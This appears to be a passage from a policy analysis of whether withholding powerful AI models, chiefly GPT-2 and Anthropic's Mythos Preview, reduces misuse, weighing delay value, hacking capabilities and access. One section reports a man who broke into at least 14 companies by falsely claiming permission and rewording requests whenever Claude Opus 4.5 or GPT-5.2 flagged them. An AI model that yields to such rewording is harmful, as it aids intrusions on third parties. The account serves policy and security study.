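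Their remedy is for each group to be more reluctant to act alone. In their model, if a release is as likely to be good as bad before anyone studies it, each of four groups should act only when its estimate of the release's value is above 1, rather than zero. Groups can also share their reasoning, vote or defer to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference the following February. Leahy followed a similar principle when he withheld his copy of GPT-2 out of respect for OpenAI's caution.

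Shevlane and Dafoe likewise say that researchers deciding whether to publish risky work should ask what they would want the whole field to do, rather than excuse publication by predicting that someone else will publish the same thing. This is a good rule if it persuades others, but a developer that follows it alone will lose customers and research, and the delay will last only until a rival releases something similar.

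History does not clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against their argument. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra defiance was useful.

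The curse also applies in reverse, when any one of several parties can block something. The most pessimistic party then decides, and useful things may not happen. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5 safe enough to sell, but the US government's order took it off the market for 19 days. The theory is therefore an argument against letting the most extreme estimate determine the outcome, and it supports withholding only where any one developer can release.

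It also describes honest disagreement, but AI companies have other reasons to release models. Z.ai gains users from an open model such as GLM-5.3 regardless of the model's effect on security, so better discussion among laboratories might not have changed the company's decision.

### A simple model of what a delay is worth

Suppose a developer withholds a model for D days and a comparable system appears after L days, where L is the catch-up time. The capability stays scarce for D or L days, whichever is shorter. The value of the delay is then:

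(misuse avoided per day × days of scarcity) + later harm prevented by preparation − benefits forgone

Each part compares the delay with an immediate release. An immediate release would also have given defenders the model, so preparation should include only the work they did better or sooner because attackers lacked the model.

| Case | Delay in days (D) | Comparable system after (L) | Days of scarcity |
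|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 264 | 189 | 189 |
| Mythos Preview, match with safeguards | 63 | 23 | 23 |
| Mythos Preview, match without safeguards | 63 | 143 | 63 |

The last 75 days of GPT-2's delay did almost nothing to keep the capability scarce, because OpenGPT-2 was already available. The first 189 days probably prevented little misuse, little of the preparation lasted, and researchers had to wait. The delay's value was probably close to zero, and we can't tell from the formula whether it was slightly positive or negative. The formula also leaves out the example OpenAI hoped to set, which might have been worth more than the delay itself.

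For Mythos Preview, D ends with the launch of Fable 5. The matching model with safeguards is GPT-5.5, and the one without them is GLM-5.3, though both matches are disputable. If GPT-5.5 was too weak to count as a match, the scarcity ended after 63 days with Fable 5.

The last row of the table understates the delay for attackers, because the public got the model only with safeguards, as Fable 5. Anthropic was still withholding the unrestricted version in early December, more than 240 days after the announcement. For an attacker who could not get past anyone's safeguards, the capability was scarce for 143 days, until GLM-5.3 arrived. A programmer who did not want the model for hacking had a good substitute after 23 days.

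Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose scarcity prevents $2 million of harm a day, preparation prevents another $30 million later, and ordinary users lose $3 million a day until GPT-5.5 gives them a substitute after 23 days. If attackers can easily bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards, the scarcity also ends after 23 days, and the delay is worth $7 million (46 + 30 − 69). If the safeguards hold until GLM-5.3 appears, the scarcity lasts 143 days and the delay is worth $247 million (286 + 30 − 69), less whatever security researchers lose because safeguards block their work. Without useful preparation, the delay loses $23 million in the first case but still gains $217 million in the second, before subtracting the researchers' losses.

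With these made-up numbers, a short delay is worthwhile only if defenders use it, while a longer period of scarcity can be worthwhile even if they don't. The real daily harm is unknown and could be far above or below $2 million.

### The case for treating hacking as special

Defenders can fix a software flaw before attackers learn to exploit it, so work done during a short delay can have a lasting effect. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) matched the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw to a patch that OpenBSD had published on 25 March, 13 days before Anthropic's announcement. Anyone who installed the patch was safe from that attack, however good later models became. GPT-2's delay allowed no such lasting fix, because a reader who learns to distrust one fake article can still believe the next.

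The withheld model can also do some of the defensive work. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, credit the Glasswing partners with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious users had a similar model. This is the best evidence that the delay produced something useful, but the figure only counts flaws found, and repairs were slow. When Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* appeared in April, 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

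Anthropic also had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. It gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits 181 times. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test involved real code, but Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, so the test did not put up-to-date users at risk.

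Willison thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also admired the decision. The think tank IAPS went further in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, urging policymakers to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk that needed urgent action.

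### Experts who doubted the claims about Mythos

Some specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech whose earlier work on disclosure Shevlane and Dafoe cite, told Scientific American that many of his colleagues considered Mythos "pretty much more of the same". Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. He compared Mythos's success on poorly defended test networks to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Marcus also guessed that it was "probably not as bad as they say" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, citing the AI security expert Heidy Khlaaf.

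Neither Swire nor Martin denied that the model was a significant advance, and AISI's tests suggest that it was. AISI called it a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly. The disagreement was mainly about how much damage the improvement would cause outside tests.

The most detailed challenge came from AISLE, the security start-up that tested small models on Anthropic's examples. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models he tried, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system when he showed them the relevant function. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

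Fort then repeated the FreeBSD test with six models and added a corrected version of the code. All six found the flaw in the original every time. But three also reported a flaw in the corrected code every time, and only one was right about both versions in all its attempts.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models also received hints, and Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit these flaws on their own. In a discussion of that piece, he distinguished the experiments from AISLE's full system, which combines models with specialist software. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he reports that this system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it.

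If Fort is right, hacking has no single value of L, because skilled teams could already find many flaws without Mythos Preview but were further behind at building difficult exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of code, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. None of Fort's models suggested this, although several suggested other approaches that he did not test.

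Fort thinks building exploits matters less to most defenders than finding flaws, judging their severity and fixing them. He presents this as a reason not to depend on Mythos, but it also supports restricting the model. If attackers need exploits more than defenders do, withholding the ability to build them hurts attackers more. The argument has limits, because a working exploit is also the most convincing way for defenders to show that a flaw is serious.

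### Hacking comes with general programming ability

A developer cannot easily withhold a model's hacking ability alone. The Decoder reported that AISI regards this ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and it beat Opus 4.6 by 31 percentage points on problems from a mathematics olympiad. Keeping it from criminals therefore also kept it from mathematicians, ordinary programmers and every security team outside the partner programme.

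Fully withholding a general-purpose model also denies access to the many people who want it for unrelated work, whereas withholding a tool made only for cloning voices mostly affects people who wanted to clone voices. Fable 5's classifiers reduce this loss of access, but only if they can distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how poorly older models made that distinction. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He gave vague instructions and said he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Fable 5 has stricter classifiers, but they cannot check whether a user is telling the truth either.

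The case also shows that a lot of crime is still possible when a developer withholds its best model. The man was not very skilled, and he did not need Mythos Preview.

### Rivals that catch up within weeks

Uren concluded in June 2026 that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on improving security. Four days earlier, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had jointly warned that AI would transform attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* adds that the agencies expected advanced AI hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, whatever developers did to restrict them.

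GLM-5.3 came out about two months later, so the agencies were roughly right about the timing. Uren's stronger claim, that open models had already made the debate about Mythos moot, was premature. The evaluation he cited had found that the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was worse at finding and exploiting flaws than closed models older than Mythos Preview.

Toner would agree with Uren that permanent restriction is hopeless, but she supports limited efforts to delay a capability's spread. Their practical advice is similar, since both want most of the effort to go into defence. A few extra weeks can help a team that has almost finished a patch for a known flaw, but they help a small hospital much less if it has nobody to install the patch.

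### Whether the announcement was publicity

Swire called Anthropic's announcement "a PR success, if nothing else". Willison, who supported the restriction, acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention. Critics had said the same about GPT-2. Swire and Martin add that security companies and the officials who protect large firms also have good reasons to stress the worst case, and Martin observes that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster.

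A developer's claim can be true even if the developer has an incentive to exaggerate, so it matters more whether outsiders can check it. AISI could check Anthropic's claims because Anthropic gave it access, but the public had much less evidence. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) and his co-author David Lie complain that Anthropic had shown a "highlight reel" without disclosing how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic did report that security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but Anthropic had selected those cases for review, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many mistakes the unfiltered output contained. Schneier and Lie want developers to publish overall performance figures and submit to independent audits, both of which are possible without releasing a model.

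Announcing a delay can also shorten it, as may have happened with GPT-3. SC Media UK reports that the founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology called the company's new system "China's version of Mythos", and that Japan's Sakana AI also compared its product to Anthropic's. These companies may have been building the same things anyway, but the announcement gave them a target and a comparison to use in advertising.

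If the developer had said nothing about the capability, defenders would have been unprepared. It could have warned people without a dramatic launch, but a quiet warning might not have persuaded many of them to act.

### Which defenders get the model first

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. Schneier and Lie accept that it was sensible to start with the makers of widely used software, since one fix can protect millions of people. But they object that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that the people a mistake would harm had no say.

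Schneier and Lie also think Mythos Preview probably works best on popular programs that resemble its training data, and less well on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could make up for the model's weaknesses, while the specialists who defend those systems had no access to it. Schneier and Lie therefore want funded access for academic researchers and experts in neglected systems. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that they had ignored the risk of abuse once professors began sharing the model with their students.

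Anthropic committed usage credits to its partners and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that millions of organisations and developers should be able to copy the partners' methods, and points them to Claude Security, a product that searches code using Anthropic's publicly available models. This gives smaller defenders some help, but with weaker models than the partners had. Fort, whose company competes for the same customers, warns against putting an important means of defence behind a single company's API.

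Because Anthropic kept the model on servers it controlled, it could have given more small defenders access without giving up that control, but it would have had to vet them and monitor what they did.
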